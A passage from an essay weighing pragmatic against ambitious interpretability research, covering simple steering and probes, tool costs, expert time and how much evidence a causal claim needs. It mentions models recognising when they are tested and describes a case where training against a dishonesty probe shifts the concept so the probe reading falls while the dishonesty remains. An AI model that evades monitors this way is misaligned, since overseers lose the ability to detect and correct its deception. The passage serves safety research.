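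The best argument for this policy is that simple methods often match or beat complex ones. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested), where simple steering worked better than complex methods. A September 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten reports that using maps of features for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results. Anthropic used a linear probe, which only compares activations with a single direction, to estimate how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test, with estimates ranging from 8% to 17%.

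A pragmatic researcher can still study circuits out of curiosity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows exploratory projects but advises researchers to limit the time they spend on them and finish with a proxy task as a check.

Critics doubt that researchers can judge understanding by a chosen downstream metric. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh calls it "quietly broken" to use interpretability tools but measure their success this way. Mechanist's "belief heads" support this criticism because amplifying them improved accuracy but did not show whether they handle beliefs or copied words.

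That might not matter until conditions change. Suppose a developer uses a probe to detect dishonesty and then trains the model to keep the probe's reading low. As Astral Codex Ten explains, training may move the concept to a different direction. The proxy score would then improve while the dishonesty remained. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem. A better proxy task could cover this failure, but someone has to understand the mechanism well enough to expect it.

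Another objection comes from a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, who argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. This is a fair point about science as a whole, but it doesn't help anyone decide which unfinished project to fund, because the same argument could be made for almost any of them.

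### Where the choice is real

As far as methods go, the dispute is mostly a false dichotomy. Steinhardt and Schwettmann worked on both a circuit-tracing pipeline and a decoder that skips circuits. Cammarata combined his own reading with AI tools. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects a set of different "microscopes" for different parts of a model rather than a single winning tool, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic, ambitious and automated interpretability as separate orientations with trade-offs between them, but also devote a section to integrating automated and human analysis.

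A small team may still have to choose between the two approaches because it can't afford both. Training an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on an H100 GPU, whereas Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 3,800 hours for a cross-layer transcoder for the similarly sized Gemma 2 9B. The transcoder lets researchers trace circuits and the oracle doesn't, so the oracle's lower training cost doesn't automatically make it the better choice.

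Expert time is limited too. In 100 hours, a researcher could read 50 to 100 attribution graphs at one to two hours each, or audit about 45 agent-run projects at the 2.2 hours that Bai and colleagues' experts needed. Automation makes this choice harder because it produces more results that someone ought to check. The DeepMind post is also partly about how to divide researchers' effort, since it argues that more of them should take the pragmatic approach "on the margin".

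Researchers also have to decide how much proof they need. Nanda discussed a modest goal for interpretability in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, and the episode's introduction suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to "muddle through", provided that other safety techniques fill the gaps. That could be enough for a monitor with many chances to notice a problem, but it is much less adequate for explaining a chain of reasoning. If a tool has an 81% chance of catching each concept (90% of 90%) and its misses are independent, it will catch all five concepts in a five-step chain only 35% of the time.

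The same evidence can be enough for one claim and not for another. A team that wants to predict when Llama will refuse a request can rely on a concept decoder once its predictions have been accurate on enough new requests. To claim that concern about liability causes the refusals, the team has to suppress the liability concepts and see whether the refusals stop. To claim that nothing else causes them, it would also have to search for other causes, using something like the completeness test that exposed large gaps in the IOI circuit.
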